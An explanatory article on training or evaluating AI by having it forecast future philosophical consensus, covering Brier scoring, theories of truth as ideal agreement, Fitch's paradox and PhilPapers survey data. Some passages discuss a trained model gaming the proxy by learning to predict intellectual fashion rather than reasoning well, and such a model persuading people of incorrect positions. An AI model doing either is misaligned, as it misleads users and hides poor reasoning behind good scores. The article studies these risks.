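# Forecasting future philosophical consensus as a training target for AI

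## Why anyone would train an AI to predict philosophers' later opinions

Forecasting future philosophical consensus is a proposed way to train and test AI on philosophy. A developer asks a model to predict what experts will think about a philosophical question at a later date, then scores the prediction for accuracy. The later date can already have passed, as long as the model has no information from the period it is forecasting. A reward or score based on these predictions is called a future-consensus target. It gives developers a numerical measure of performance in a field that has no agreed set of correct answers.

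The lack of an answer key matters because of how language models improve. A model first learns to predict text. Developers then refine it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best when grading is easy and reliable, as it is when a program can be tested or a sum checked. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, published in April 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, attributes the skill of coding agents partly to this easy access to the truth about what works. The article also asks what would play that role for conceptual research, where a grader would have to distinguish a clarification that really clarifies from one that merely satisfies the reader.

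Philosophy is very different from coding because no experiment settles whether, for example, free will is compatible with determinism, and two people can know all the same arguments and still disagree. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog calls this the biggest part of the challenge, and rates current models' philosophical answers below those of doctoral students and above those of most undergraduates. The post still gives a probability of about 60% that AIs able to answer important moral questions correctly are possible in principle. But it isn't obvious what to reward when training them.

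### Where the right answers could come from

A developer needs examples of good performance to train or test a model. Owain Evans calls these examples gold standards in *Vintage Large Language Models*, a short talk on training models on old text. He lists three sources for them: current humans, algorithms and historical data.

The usual choice is to have people read the model's answers and say which are better, then train the model towards the answers they prefer. The *AI Philosophy Competition*, whose deadline for entries was 31 October 2026, also uses human judges, but not to train a model. A committee of philosophers, including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, is marking essays written mainly by AI, with results due at the end of January. The weakness of human judging is that judges can only reward what they can recognise as good, so a committee in 1935 would have marked essays by the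 standards of 1935.

An algorithm can do the grading when somebody can write down the rules for it. Evans's example is game-playing, where a computer can work out who won. Evans also counts neural networks trained to imitate human raters as algorithmic grading, though their standards come from the people they imitate. Nobody has written down rules for judging arguments about free will.

The remaining source of feedback is history. A model that has read nothing after a certain date can make predictions or proposals, and the developer can compare them with what people went on to say and do. Evans suggests giving a model text up to 1989 to see whether it can reinvent the web or behavioural economics, or giving another model text up to 2019 and asking it to forecast the course of the pandemic from the first evidence. With a future-consensus target, the developer also uses history, but compares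 the model's answers with philosophers' later opinions instead of later inventions and events. This is riskier than it looks, because anyone can confirm that the web works, whereas a later opinion could still be wrong.

### One case: from 1935 to 1965

Suppose a developer has a vintage language model, which is one trained only on text written before a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff. In this case the cutoff is the end of 1935. Such models exist. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one with 7.24 billion parameters, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes one for Classical Chinese. The developer's model was trained on writing by the logical positivists and their opponents. The positivists held that a statement has meaning only if it is true by definition or if some observation could count for or against it.

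The developer asks how likely it is that most philosophers will have given up logical positivism by 1965. The model reasons for a few pages and answers 0.7. The developer checks the record of philosophy in 1965, finds that most had given it up, and gives the model a reward that depends on how close the forecast was to the outcome. The developer repeats this with several hundred more questions, including many on which opinion hardly changed. Over many rounds, the algorithm strengthens whatever habits of reasoning preceded accurate forecasts. If the developer only records the scores without updating the model, the exercise is a backtest, which tests a forecasting method on past events using only information available before they happened.

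The developer ultimately wants to predict opinions that philosophers have not yet formed. A model that could have predicted in 1935 what philosophers would think in 1965 might also be able to predict what they will think thirty years from now about questions such as machine consciousness or the ethics of creating new people. If those later views are better than today's, predicting them would let people benefit from the debate before it happens.

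Forecasting skill is relevant to philosophy because one good way to predict that philosophers will abandon a theory is to find its flaws before they do. The logical positivists held that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or can be tested by observation. This criterion seems to fail its own test, since it is not obviously true by definition and it is hard to say what observation would bear on it. A model that identified this problem in 1935, and how hard it was to repair, would have had grounds to predict the criterion's decline. But a model could reach the same forecast, say a 70% probability of decline, by using data on which professors were near retirement and which departments were hiring, and it would receive the same score.

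### Who wants this, and whose idea it is

People wanted philosophically competent AI before anyone proposed training it to predict philosophers' later opinions. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and cryptocurrency, has argued for it the longest. Dai (2019), in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, argued that a powerful AI guided by wrong philosophical ideas would probably waste the future on an astronomical scale, and in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) Dai asked why almost nobody else was working on the problem. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives a more everyday reason in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. He argues that AIs will constantly face cases that human concepts were never built for, and that extending concepts to such cases is a large part of what philosophers do. His leading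 example is manipulation. An AI that can predict exactly how a person will react to each possible phrasing needs a view about which phrasings are fair, and it can't just ask the person, because phrasing that question raises the same problem. Forethought worries about irreversible decisions, such as handing the universe over to digital minds that turn out not to be conscious, or mistreating ones that are.

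Not everyone accepts that there is a problem here to work on. One long reply to Dai's 2023 post objected that there may be no correct way of doing philosophy, and that people who reason abstractly without regular contact with reality mostly get confused. The second objection is a reason to try a future-consensus target, because a model's predictions about later opinions can be shown to be wrong. This would carry little weight with Carlsmith, who grants that one can learn how ethical thinking changes and where points of agreement form, but says that whether the agreement is right is a different question and that such points of consensus "feel much less like 'ground truth'".

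The full proposal does not seem to have a single author, but parts of it appear in several places. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considered using a model that predicts text to "pull forward insights from the future", for instance by having it continue a document with a future date. But a model may not try to predict the future at all. When given such a document, GPT-3.5 seemed to write from the standpoint of the present. A commenter on Dai's 2019 essay suggested building successive models of philosophy and testing them on unseen human reasoning. Dai was unpersuaded, partly because much of what drives philosophical reasoning is never written down. *ProgressGym*, a set of tools and tests for learning how morals change, uses nine centuries of text and 18 historical language models, and one of its three challenges is to anticipate moral progress.

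The most similar existing work is probably *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026). Ghenis gives language models the results of a long-running American opinion survey up to a cutoff year and asks them to predict later percentages. In one prompt, the model sees the share of Americans who say same-sex relations are not wrong, from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021, and must predict the figure for 2024. The stated purpose is to help with alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the right goals and values, because developers could forecast how values will be distributed instead of having to choose one moral theory. The design is very close to a future-consensus target, but the survey covers the general public, and Ghenis uses the scores to test models rather than train them.

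### How to score a forecast

A developer who trains an AI to forecast needs a reward that does not favor claiming more confidence than the AI has. The standard choice is based on the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better, so the reward would be the score with its sign reversed. A forecast of 0.7 scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not.

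Squaring the gap has a purpose. Say the model believes an event has probability p and announces q. Its expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right does not depend on what the model announces. The second is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the model does best, by its own lights, when it announces what it believes. A rule with this property is a proper scoring rule. Here is what a model that believes 0.7 can expect from four different announcements:

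| Announced probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score, given a belief of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

If a model's honest forecast is 0.7, a rule that squares the gap between forecast and outcome gives 0.9 and 0.5 the same expected penalty, which is higher than the penalty for 0.7. The more obvious rule, which doesn't square the gap, would train the model to overclaim, because an honest 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.42 and a claim of certainty only 0.30.

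A forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), so 0.25 is a useful baseline for knowing nothing. Ghenis reports that early GPT-4 models scored about 0.25 on questions from public forecasting platforms, and that combining forecasts from several sources lowered the score to about 0.12. Neither score establishes what would count as good in philosophy, because opinion there often moves slowly and anyone can score well on a question by correctly predicting little change.

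Proper scoring secures honesty only about what philosophers will think. Suppose a model in 1935 had found a decisive objection to positivism but predicted that philosophers would ignore it for another thirty years. It would maximize its expected score by reporting a low probability that positivism would decline in that time, and it would get no credit for being right about positivism.

### The proxy and what pressure does to it

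Later opinion is therefore a proxy, something measurable that is rewarded in place of the actual goal, which here is philosophical truth or good reasoning. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) points out that a language model built to predict text will predict falsehoods wherever the text is likely to contain them. Similarly, if the philosophers of 1965 were wrong about something, a model well trained to predict their opinions will learn to give the same wrong answer.

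According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose we rank a hundred models that have had no training in opinion forecasting by how well they predict the philosophy of 1965. The models at the top may well be the ones that follow arguments best, since they have had no occasion to learn another way to make these predictions. If we then train one of them on the score, the algorithm will strengthen anything that raises it, whether that is insight or a knack for spotting which schools have the most graduate students. If the knack is easier to learn, the model will probably learn the knack. The earlier ranking was real evidence about the hundred untrained models, but it is rather weak evidence about the trained one.

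Forethought uses the term "epistemic misalignment" for the general danger that powerful tools steer people's thinking away from the truth and nobody can detect it, because doing so would require the correct answers that people lack.

### Evaluating, selecting, training

How worrying this is depends on how the developer uses the score. Discussions often fail to distinguish between uses that need quite different amounts of evidence.

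The most modest use is evaluation. A developer runs a backtest and reports that one model forecasts philosophical opinion better than another, without using the result to train either one. The backtest needs many fair questions, and the model must not have access to information from after the cutoff. A reader who suspects that the score measures skill at predicting intellectual fashion can weigh it against other evidence, such as the verdicts of human judges.

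Selecting among methods asks for more. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay by the researcher Lukas Finnveden, imagines a capable model that has seen no data from the last 3 years, or 30, or possibly 300, and proposes using it as a laboratory for finding out which kinds of reasoning do well at long range. Do arguments from analogy tend to hold up? The essay wants lessons that a person can understand, in preference to a prompt of 100,000 words that works for no reason anyone can give, since an intelligible lesson has a better chance of carrying over to new questions. That carrying-over is the extra thing a developer has to show. A method that did well on the philosophy of 1935 must also do well on today's, and a method that is good for forecasting opinion must be good for philosophy. Luck comes in as well. If a developer tries fifty methods on forty questions,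 the winner will owe part of its lead to chance, and only questions kept back for a second round will reveal how much. (Carl Shulman's plan, which Bentham's Bulldog describes, also selects among methods of reasoning, but by their success on questions with checkable answers in fields such as mathematics and the physical sciences.)

Training on the score needs the strongest justification of any use, because training puts the most pressure on the proxy. The developer has to show that good forecasters still tend to be good philosophers after thousands of updates that reward only forecasting, and that requires a separate measure of philosophical quality that was not used in training. Failure could also leave things worse than before. *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?* raises the worry that training an AI to be better at philosophy would make it better at persuading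 people of incorrect positions, because it is so hard to tell when a position is incorrect. A model that has learned in detail what philosophers come to believe would seem well equipped to do that.

Carlsmith distinguishes the capability to do philosophy as humans would endorse it on reflection from the disposition to do it that way. Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to acquire the capability more or less by default, and expects the disposition to be hard. A future-consensus reward bears mainly on the capability, since it rewards a model for predicting where human reflection will lead. A further gap, then, is that the reward does not measure whether the model reasons that way itself when someone asks it what is true rather than what philosophers will say.

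## Choosing the target: actual future opinion or ideal agreement at the end of inquiry

The developer in the 1935 example checked philosophers' opinions in 1965, but that year was arbitrary. Checking in a different year, or asking a different group of people, might have given a different answer. The choice of target therefore affects which habits of reasoning the reward strengthens.

The target could be actual opinion at a named date, which somebody can look up or survey, though the philosophers of that year may be mistaken. It could instead be end-of-inquiry agreement, the opinion that inquirers would share if they investigated as long and as well as possible, whether or not anyone ever does. This is much more closely connected to truth, because such inquirers would have found any mistakes. But nobody will ever observe it, so the developer has no outcome for computing the Brier score.

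That rules out training on ideal agreement directly. Ideal agreement still matters, because a developer who rewards accurate forecasts of actual opinion presumably hopes that opinion will move towards something better, and it helps to know what that is.

### What ideal agreement would be

The best-known account of truth as ideal agreement comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), he defined truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". One of his examples was the speed of light. Scientists measured it in several unrelated ways, including from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and Peirce expected their results to converge as they improved their methods.

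Peirce did not expect convergence from philosophers who choose the belief that fits best with the system they already have. He complained that they do not seem to believe disputes will ever end, and that their method would lead someone else to a different conclusion. This matters for anyone who cites Peirce in support of a future-consensus target, because the convergence he described comes from a method of investigation, not from the passage of time. It is also unclear how confident he was, since he called the expected convergence a "great law" in one version of the passage and a "great hope" in the other.

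In *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, Crispin Wright (2000) points out that philosophers now use "Peircean" for a view that Peirce may never have held. On this view, a claim is true if and only if people would believe it after examining it under ideal conditions, whether or not they ever reach agreement.

Hilary Putnam defended something similar in his 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*, which described truth as an idealisation of rational acceptability. He compared ideal conditions for judging a claim to frictionless surfaces, which nobody can produce. In 1990 he added that he had never imagined one situation that was ideal for every question, and that each claim has its own good conditions. To judge whether there is a chair in Putnam's study, for example, a person should look while in the study, in good light, with working eyes and a clear head.

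A developer who wanted to use Putnam's version would need to list good conditions for judging questions such as whether it is possible to wrong a fish, which is harder than listing them for claims about a chair. The list can't include "whatever it takes to get the answer right". As Wright notes, even the most extreme realist, who thinks truth has nothing to do with what people could find out, would accept a principle with that clause.

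Wright (2001), in *Minimalism, Deflationism, Pragmatism, Pluralism*, offers an alternative that does not need an end of inquiry. A claim is superassertible if somebody has, or could get, a justification for it that would survive any amount of further scrutiny and new information. For instance, the claim that the positivists' criterion of meaning fails its own test is superassertible if the case for it would hold up against everything anyone could go on to discover. We can understand this definition if we know what it is for information to improve, without having to imagine information that can't be improved.

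Superassertibility is probably the easiest of these ideals to approximate, since a developer can at least check whether a justification has survived so far. But Wright accepts that the evidence for a superassertible claim might be positive but permanently weak, so survival doesn't show that a justification is strong. Edwards (1996), in *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility*, objects that many tests can go wrong even under ideal conditions, and revises the concept to allow for this.

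The remaining two ideals concern values. Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory, published in 1952, explains moral claims about an act or situation by how an imagined judge would react to it. The judge knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine all of them, is free of personal interests and passions, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth left moral facts out of the judge's knowledge because the theory would otherwise explain what is right by the reactions of someone who already knows what is right.

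*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposes a goal for a very powerful AI. In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In a clear sense, Fred wants box B. Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to all of humanity's wishes. It is what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they hope to be, and had developed together for longer. It includes only the wishes that would then agree.

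Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today. Fred would accept box B at once, but he would not understand his own extrapolated wishes if the distance were great enough. Similarly, a model that correctly predicted the philosophical views of very distant inquirers might give answers that no living philosopher could check.

### Truths that nobody could agree on

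If truth is what inquirers would eventually agree on, facts that have left no evidence are hard to account for. Peirce raised this problem himself, citing forgotten details of history and the lost books of the ancients. He replied that, for any clear question, it is "unphilosophical" to suppose that investigation would never answer it if carried far enough. A few years earlier, he wrote, nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of. That example is encouraging, but one surprising success doesn't show that we can answer every question.

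Putnam had given up his earlier view by the early 1990s, and he then used the Lizzie Borden case to explain why truth can go beyond what anyone can establish. A jury acquitted Borden of the 1892 axe murders of her father and stepmother, and the case remains unsolved. Putnam argued that if she killed them, the claim that she did is true simply because she did, whether or not we can find out. Wright thinks that someone who ties truth to ideal conditions for judging can agree. Such conditions did exist, for example for a witness in the house, but we can't get to them now.

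Other facts may never have been knowable. Hoffmann's *Truth, Superassertability, and Conceivability* gives the example of the inside of a black hole, from which no information can escape. There could be a truth about what kind of matter is in there that no evidence could ever justify anyone in asserting. Wright replies that such objections apply one subject at a time. If physics contains truths that no evidence could reach, then superassertibility is not the same as truth in physics, but it could still be the same as truth in some other field. This reply seems reasonable for much of philosophy, where hidden facts are much harder to imagine than in physics. For example, it is hard to imagine a fact about whether lying is wrong that no argument or experience could ever bear on.

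Frederic Fitch's argument uses logic alone to show that some truths are impossible to know, unless people already know everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) gives the proof, which goes roughly as follows. Let Kp mean that somebody, at some time, knows that p.

1. Suppose that every truth is knowable, so that if p is true, Kp is possible.
2. Suppose also that there is some truth p that nobody ever knows. Perhaps Peirce owned an even number of books on his fiftieth birthday and nobody ever counts them. Then "p, and nobody ever knows that p" is true.
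3. By step 1, it must be possible for somebody to know that whole sentence.
4. A person who knew it would know both halves. They would know that p, and they would know that nobody ever knows that p.
5. People can only know what is true. So if this person knows that nobody ever knows that p, then nobody ever knows that p.
6. But this person does know that p. That is a contradiction, so it is impossible to know the sentence, and step 3 is false.

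So at least one of the two suppositions must be false. Someone who still holds that every truth is knowable has to accept that each truth, including the truth about Peirce's books, is known by somebody at some time.

Fitch published the proof in 1963, but it came from an anonymous referee in 1945. Sixty years later, scholars identified the referee as the logician Alonzo Church. Fitch was trying to protect the theory that something is valuable to a person if knowing some truth would make them want it, which is very close to Yudkowsky's example of Fred and the diamond. The theory goes wrong if it includes truths that nobody could know, so Fitch restricted it to knowable ones.

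Philosophers have proposed several replies to the proof. Timothy Williamson observed that the last step, from "no truth is unknown" to "every truth is known", fails in intuitionistic logic, which has no rule for cancelling a double negation. But the intuitionist still has to accept that no truth is unknown, which sounds nearly as bad. Dorothy Edgington proposed that someone in a merely possible situation could know that p is true and unknown in ours, and critics asked how that person could have thoughts about our situation in particular. Neil Tennant exempts any sentence that nobody could know without contradiction, which his critics call ad hoc. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no consensus about where the proof goes wrong, if it does.

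The charge of being ad hoc matters for a theory of truth, but a developer writing a list of questions can ignore it. The developer can leave out questions about what nobody will ever know or believe, which include very few philosophical questions.

### When reaching the ideal would change the answer

A more practical problem is the conditional fallacy, which Robert Shope described in 1978. People commit it when they explain the truth of a claim by what would happen in some other situation, but overlook that the situation could change whether the claim is true.

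Wright's counterexample to the Peircean view is the claim that inquiry will never reach ideal conditions, which is probably true. The view counts this claim as true only if people in ideal conditions would believe it, and they wouldn't, because inquiry would have reached those conditions. So the view makes the claim false and implies that inquiry will someday reach ideal conditions.

Alvin Plantinga had found a stranger result in 1982 by considering the claim that conditions are ideal already. Call it Q. On the Peircean view, Q is true if and only if people would believe Q if conditions were ideal. Brogaard and Salerno (2005), in *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy*, reconstruct what follows:

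- Suppose that Q is true. Then, by the view itself, people would believe Q if conditions were ideal. Conditions are ideal, so people believe Q.
- So if Q is true, people believe it. This follows from a theory that is supposed to hold necessarily, so it holds necessarily too.
- It follows that people would believe Q if conditions were ideal. But that is exactly what the view requires for Q to be true, so Q is true.

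So conditions are already ideal, and a further step shows that they are necessarily ideal. Plantinga concluded that the only sensible way to hold such a view is to believe in God, since no human inquirer is necessarily in ideal conditions.

Brogaard and Salerno reply that Plantinga's proof assumes a single set of conditions that is ideal for every question, so it fails if each claim has its own good conditions, as Putnam thought. But they find another claim that causes trouble even then, namely that conditions are ideal for judging whether some statement is true. Any conditions ideal for judging this claim are ideal for judging some statement, so they make the claim true. By similar reasoning, the claim is necessarily true, which would mean that there couldn't have been a universe without thinkers.

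Wright avoids the absurd results by restricting the link between truth and belief to good conditions. If people did examine a claim under good enough conditions, it would be true if and only if they believed it. Nothing follows about whether the claim is true now, when conditions are worse. Wright accepts that this restricted link can't be an analysis of truth. A developer who wants a reliable judge and doesn't need a definition of truth loses little by accepting that limit.

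The same mistake could easily get into a forecasting question. Suppose the developer asks whether philosophers in 2056 will think it wrong to raise animals for food. By then, meat grown from cells may be so cheap that nobody has any reason to raise animals. The philosophers might correctly judge that raising them is wrong in 2056, but we could infer little from that about 2026. It would be better to ask whether they will think people in 2026 were wrong to raise animals for food, given the food those people could buy.

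### More than one place to stop

Two groups of inquirers could know every non-moral fact, make no errors and have unlimited time, but start from different moral views. One group might start out very confident that nobody may use a person merely as a means, and the other that suffering matters equally wherever it occurs. Firth's list of traits doesn't guarantee that they will end up agreeing, because his judge is normal in all other respects and normal people can differ in their moral views.

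Yudkowsky expected this kind of problem. He thought that different possible futures of the same person would probably design different AIs. He calls the unpredictability of an extrapolation its "spread" and its self-contradiction "muddle", and argues that both should make an AI more cautious. Where humanity's course is still undecided, he thinks the AI should keep options open and wait. It should also consider how strong and settled preferences are rather than just counting votes, so a strong, settled preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, he says a young AI should stop or call a programmer rather than guess.

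A forecasting target could reflect this caution by allowing a third outcome for questions on which ideal inquirers would split. If truth depends on what such inquirers could establish, then, as Wright says, following Michael Dummett, we have no guarantee that either a claim or its denial is true. Scoring these questions as 1 or 0 would then reward a model for guessing which camp was larger. Someone could insist that one camp is right anyway, but would then have to give up the idea that truth is whatever ideal inquirers agree on.

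### Later opinion as evidence

Actual future opinion avoids most of these puzzles, since philosophers in 2056 will either hold a view or not. But they could be wrong, and Peirce granted that human perversity could conceivably lead everyone to accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the human race lasts. He thought the true opinion would then be the one that some later species of investigators reached.

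Karl Popper made the moral version of this objection in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), where he attacked what he called moral futurism, the view that whatever morality is going to prevail is thereby right. He had Marx's theory of history in mind, and regarded moral futurism as the old doctrine that might is right, with future power in place of present power. Suppose we learned that a tyranny would conquer the world and teach everybody to approve of it. That would not show that tyranny is good. Even someone who could predict the eventual winners would still have to make a moral choice about whether to side with them.

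In *Surprised by Joy* (1955), C. S. Lewis similarly criticized "chronological snobbery", the assumption that an idea is discredited because it has gone out of date. Lewis thought we should ask whether somebody had refuted the idea or whether it had merely died away "as fashions do". If a model is trained to forecast future consensus, people might make the same mistake about current views, regarding one as discredited just because the model predicts that philosophers will drop it.

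The best defence is that a developer can treat later opinion as evidence of what is true without assuming that later opinion makes it true. This answers Popper, who criticised people who inferred what is right from what will win. It also makes Lewis's question one of degree, because the strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely philosophers are to accept a claim if it is true than if it is false.

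Suppose a claim has a 50% probability of being true, and philosophers would accept it by 2056 with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Learning that they accepted it would then raise its probability to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. If the two figures were 0.7 and 0.5, its probability would rise to only about 58%. If acceptance depended only on fashion, the figures would be equal and the probability would stay at 50%. These numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones for any philosophical question.

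There is some reason to expect the gap to be positive, because later philosophers can read both the earlier arguments and the objections to them, though they can also forget good arguments or hire people who dislike those arguments. Even if the gap is positive, someone using a model in 2026 has only a forecast of the evidence, which is weaker than the evidence itself. If the model can output the argument behind its forecast, the user would usually do better to examine that argument than to rely on the forecast.

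### Targets in between

A developer could compromise between a plain survey and agreement at the end of inquiry by counting only specialists, who know the relevant arguments best. But people don't choose their specialism at random. Philosophers of religion are far more likely than other philosophers to believe in God, probably in part because believers are more likely to want to study the subject.

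Another option is to give a panel the main arguments on each side and record its members' opinions after a fixed period of deliberation. This resembles Putnam's chair example, since the developer has to state what the good conditions are. It gives results quickly, but the members can only consider existing arguments and any they come up with in the time allowed. Whoever prepares the reading list also has a lot of influence over the outcome.

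A third compromise is to count an opinion only if it stays stable for 50 years. This roughly approximates superassertibility and filters out short-lived fashions. But in December 2026, no consensus formed after 1976 could qualify, so the rule is useful mainly for backtests. Errors can also last much longer than 50 years. For many centuries, for example, most philosophers who wrote about slavery accepted it.

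| Target | When the developer gets an answer | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| All philosophers' opinion at a date | On that date | Any assurance that the opinion is well informed |
| Specialists' opinion at a date | On that date | A group whose views did not influence who joined it |
| A panel's opinion after a fixed period of deliberation | Weeks or months after it starts | Arguments that nobody has thought of yet |
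| Opinion that stays stable for 50 years | At least 50 years after it forms | Recent questions and quick feedback |
| End-of-inquiry agreement | Never | Any score at all |

A developer could also use more than one of these targets, for instance by training a model to forecast historical opinion and having a deliberating panel separately judge its philosophical reasoning. If the forecasts kept improving while the panel rated the reasoning lower and lower, the model would probably have learned to follow philosophical fashion. But its reasoning might instead have surpassed the panel's, and the developer could not tell which had happened from the scores alone.

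## Choosing the questions: does philosophy converge enough

Once the developer has decided whose later opinion to count, somebody has to write several hundred questions. Philosophers need to eventually settle some of them, because otherwise a model can score well by always predicting stalemate. Their agreement also has to be some evidence that the answer is right. Philosophers have long argued about both points, usually in debates about whether philosophy makes progress.

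### The case for pessimism

Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, argues that philosophy makes some progress but much less than the hard sciences. He starts with the questions that people in a field considered its big ones at the start of a period, such as whether there is a god or how the mind relates to the body. He then measures progress by how much agreement has grown on the answer that is most popular at the end of the period. He calls this growth collective convergence, and counts it as large if it matches the growth in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology on their own big questions over the same period.

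Chalmers suggests in a footnote that one way to measure agreement is Krippendorff's alpha. It equals 1 − D/E, where D is how often pairs of people disagree and E is how often they would disagree by chance. Suppose a question has two answers and chance means tossing a coin, so that E is 0.5. If 60% of philosophers choose one answer, two philosophers picked at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, and alpha is only 0.04, which is hardly more agreement than coin tosses would produce. With 80% on one side, alpha is 0.36, and with 95% it is 0.81.

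The 2009 PhilPapers Survey had thirty questions for professional philosophers, and on 23 of them the leading answer had less than 60% support. Nobody ran such a survey in 1909, so Chalmers compares two lists of problems from around that time. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert listed 23 problems for his field, and by Chalmers's count mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven more. Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912, and philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of its problems.

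The comparison is a little unfair, since Hilbert wanted problems that mathematicians had some hope of solving and Russell was writing an introduction for general readers. *Does Philosophy Make Less Progress than Other Academic Fields?* (2024) concludes that no existing measure, including the one Chalmers proposes, is suitable for comparing whole fields. But a developer doesn't need to know how philosophy compares with other fields, because if few big philosophical questions settle, there will be few outcomes to learn from regardless.

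Peter van Inwagen is more pessimistic. Physicists disagree about the newest ideas but have a large body of settled theory, whereas in philosophy, he wrote in 2004, the cutting edge "is pretty much the whole of it". He added that if most philosophers do agree on a thesis, it is a negative one. Eric Dietrich holds that philosophy makes no progress at all. In *Thinking about Progress*, Dellsén, Lawler and Norton connect this pessimism with the observation that philosophical theories are rarely abandoned. Many philosophers still defend versions of Aristotle's philosophy, for example, while no serious physicist believes his physics.

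Chalmers's partial explanation is that philosophers can nearly always deny a premise. A proof or an experiment starts from something that almost everyone in the field accepts, but an argument for a bold philosophical conclusion usually includes a premise that opponents can reject without unacceptable consequences. They reject it and improve their theory. A forecaster who finds a strong argument against a theory should therefore expect its defenders to revise the theory rather than abandon it.

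Van Inwagen and Colin McGinn suspect that humans are not clever enough to answer the big questions, while Chalmers leaves open whether they are. If van Inwagen and McGinn are right, even a perfect forecast of human opinion would not contain the answers.

### Solved problems with famous names

In *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, Stoljar defends what he calls reasonable optimism, the view that philosophers have solved reasonably many of their problems and that we should expect them to solve reasonably many more. He thinks people overlook the solutions because a new problem often goes by the old one's name.

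His main example is the mind-body problem as Descartes posed it. Stoljar reconstructs it as three claims that cannot all be true:

- Every truth is a truth about extension in space, or depends on such truths.
- Truths about consciousness are not like that.
- There are truths about consciousness.

If matter just is extension, as Descartes thought, then materialism amounts to the first claim. Later philosophers and scientists decided that matter fills space but isn't identical to it. That removed Descartes's reason for thinking that consciousness couldn't depend on matter, so Stoljar counts the problem as solved. He treats Hume's problem of induction the same way. Hume's argument assumed that observed cases can support a prediction only if they logically guarantee it, and hardly any philosopher now believes this.

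One objection is that this progress is merely negative. Stoljar replies that if three claims are inconsistent, the only way to solve the problem is to reject or change one. He also argues that a solution still counts as progress if it raises a new problem. A historian who explains the Second World War by the First has made progress, even though someone can then ask what caused the First. A critical reply, *Is There Progress in Philosophy? The Case for Taking History Seriously*, maintains that some controversies about the mind are essentially unchanged since the 17th century.

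A developer can avoid that dispute by wording questions carefully. In 1650, "Is matter the same thing as extension?" would have been a good forecasting question, while "Is the mind physical?" would have been a hopeless one because it is still open. But we know to ask the first question because we know philosophers gave up the claim that matter is extension. In 1650 that claim was one of many assumptions they might have given up, and a fair test would have to include the others.

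Another optimistic argument is that philosophy's successes stop being counted as philosophy. When people find a reliable way to answer a philosophical question, they start a new science and stop calling the question philosophical, as happened with physics, psychology and linguistics. Chalmers accepts part of this but points out that the new sciences often left the biggest question unanswered. Psychology has not settled how mind relates to body, and linguistics has not settled the deepest questions about meaning. The developer should still include questions that later left philosophy, because a forecaster at the time could not have known which ones would leave. But success on them may reflect skill at predicting science, so it would be sensible to report those scores separately.

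### What philosophers agreed on in 2020

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey reached a wider group of philosophers and asked 100 questions. These are the shares of respondents who accepted or leaned toward some of the views:

| View | Share in 2020 |
|---|---|
| First-trimester abortion is permissible | 81.7% |
| Non-sceptical realism (there is an external world and we can know about it) | 79.5% |
| Capital punishment is impermissible | 75.1% |
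| A priori knowledge exists (some knowledge does not rest on experience) | 72.8% |
| Moral realism (there are objective moral truths) | 62.1% |
| Free will is compatible with determinism | 59.2% |
| Virtue ethics / deontology / consequentialism | 37.0% / 32.1% / 30.6% |
| Knowledge is justified true belief | 23.6% |
| Formalism about the foundations of mathematics | 6.2% |

Respondents could choose more than one ethical theory, so the shares overlap slightly. Even so, the field splits three ways on what makes actions right, one of the biggest questions in ethics. The 79.5% for realism about the external world is less impressive than it looks because, as Chalmers remarked of the similar result in 2009, the bigger question is arguably how we know about that world.

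The figure for knowledge is the most awkward for optimists. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. In a similar case, a woman reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, but she doesn't seem to know the time. Van Inwagen and Chalmers both cite the rejection of this theory as a rare case of agreement among philosophers. Yet in 2020 nearly a quarter of respondents still accepted it. Only about 63% clearly rejected it, either by preferring another analysis or by holding that knowledge has none, and the rest gave some other answer. A developer who required 80% agreement would have to count philosophy's best-known refutation as unsettled. There is much more agreement on Van Inwagen's other example, the rejection of formalism.

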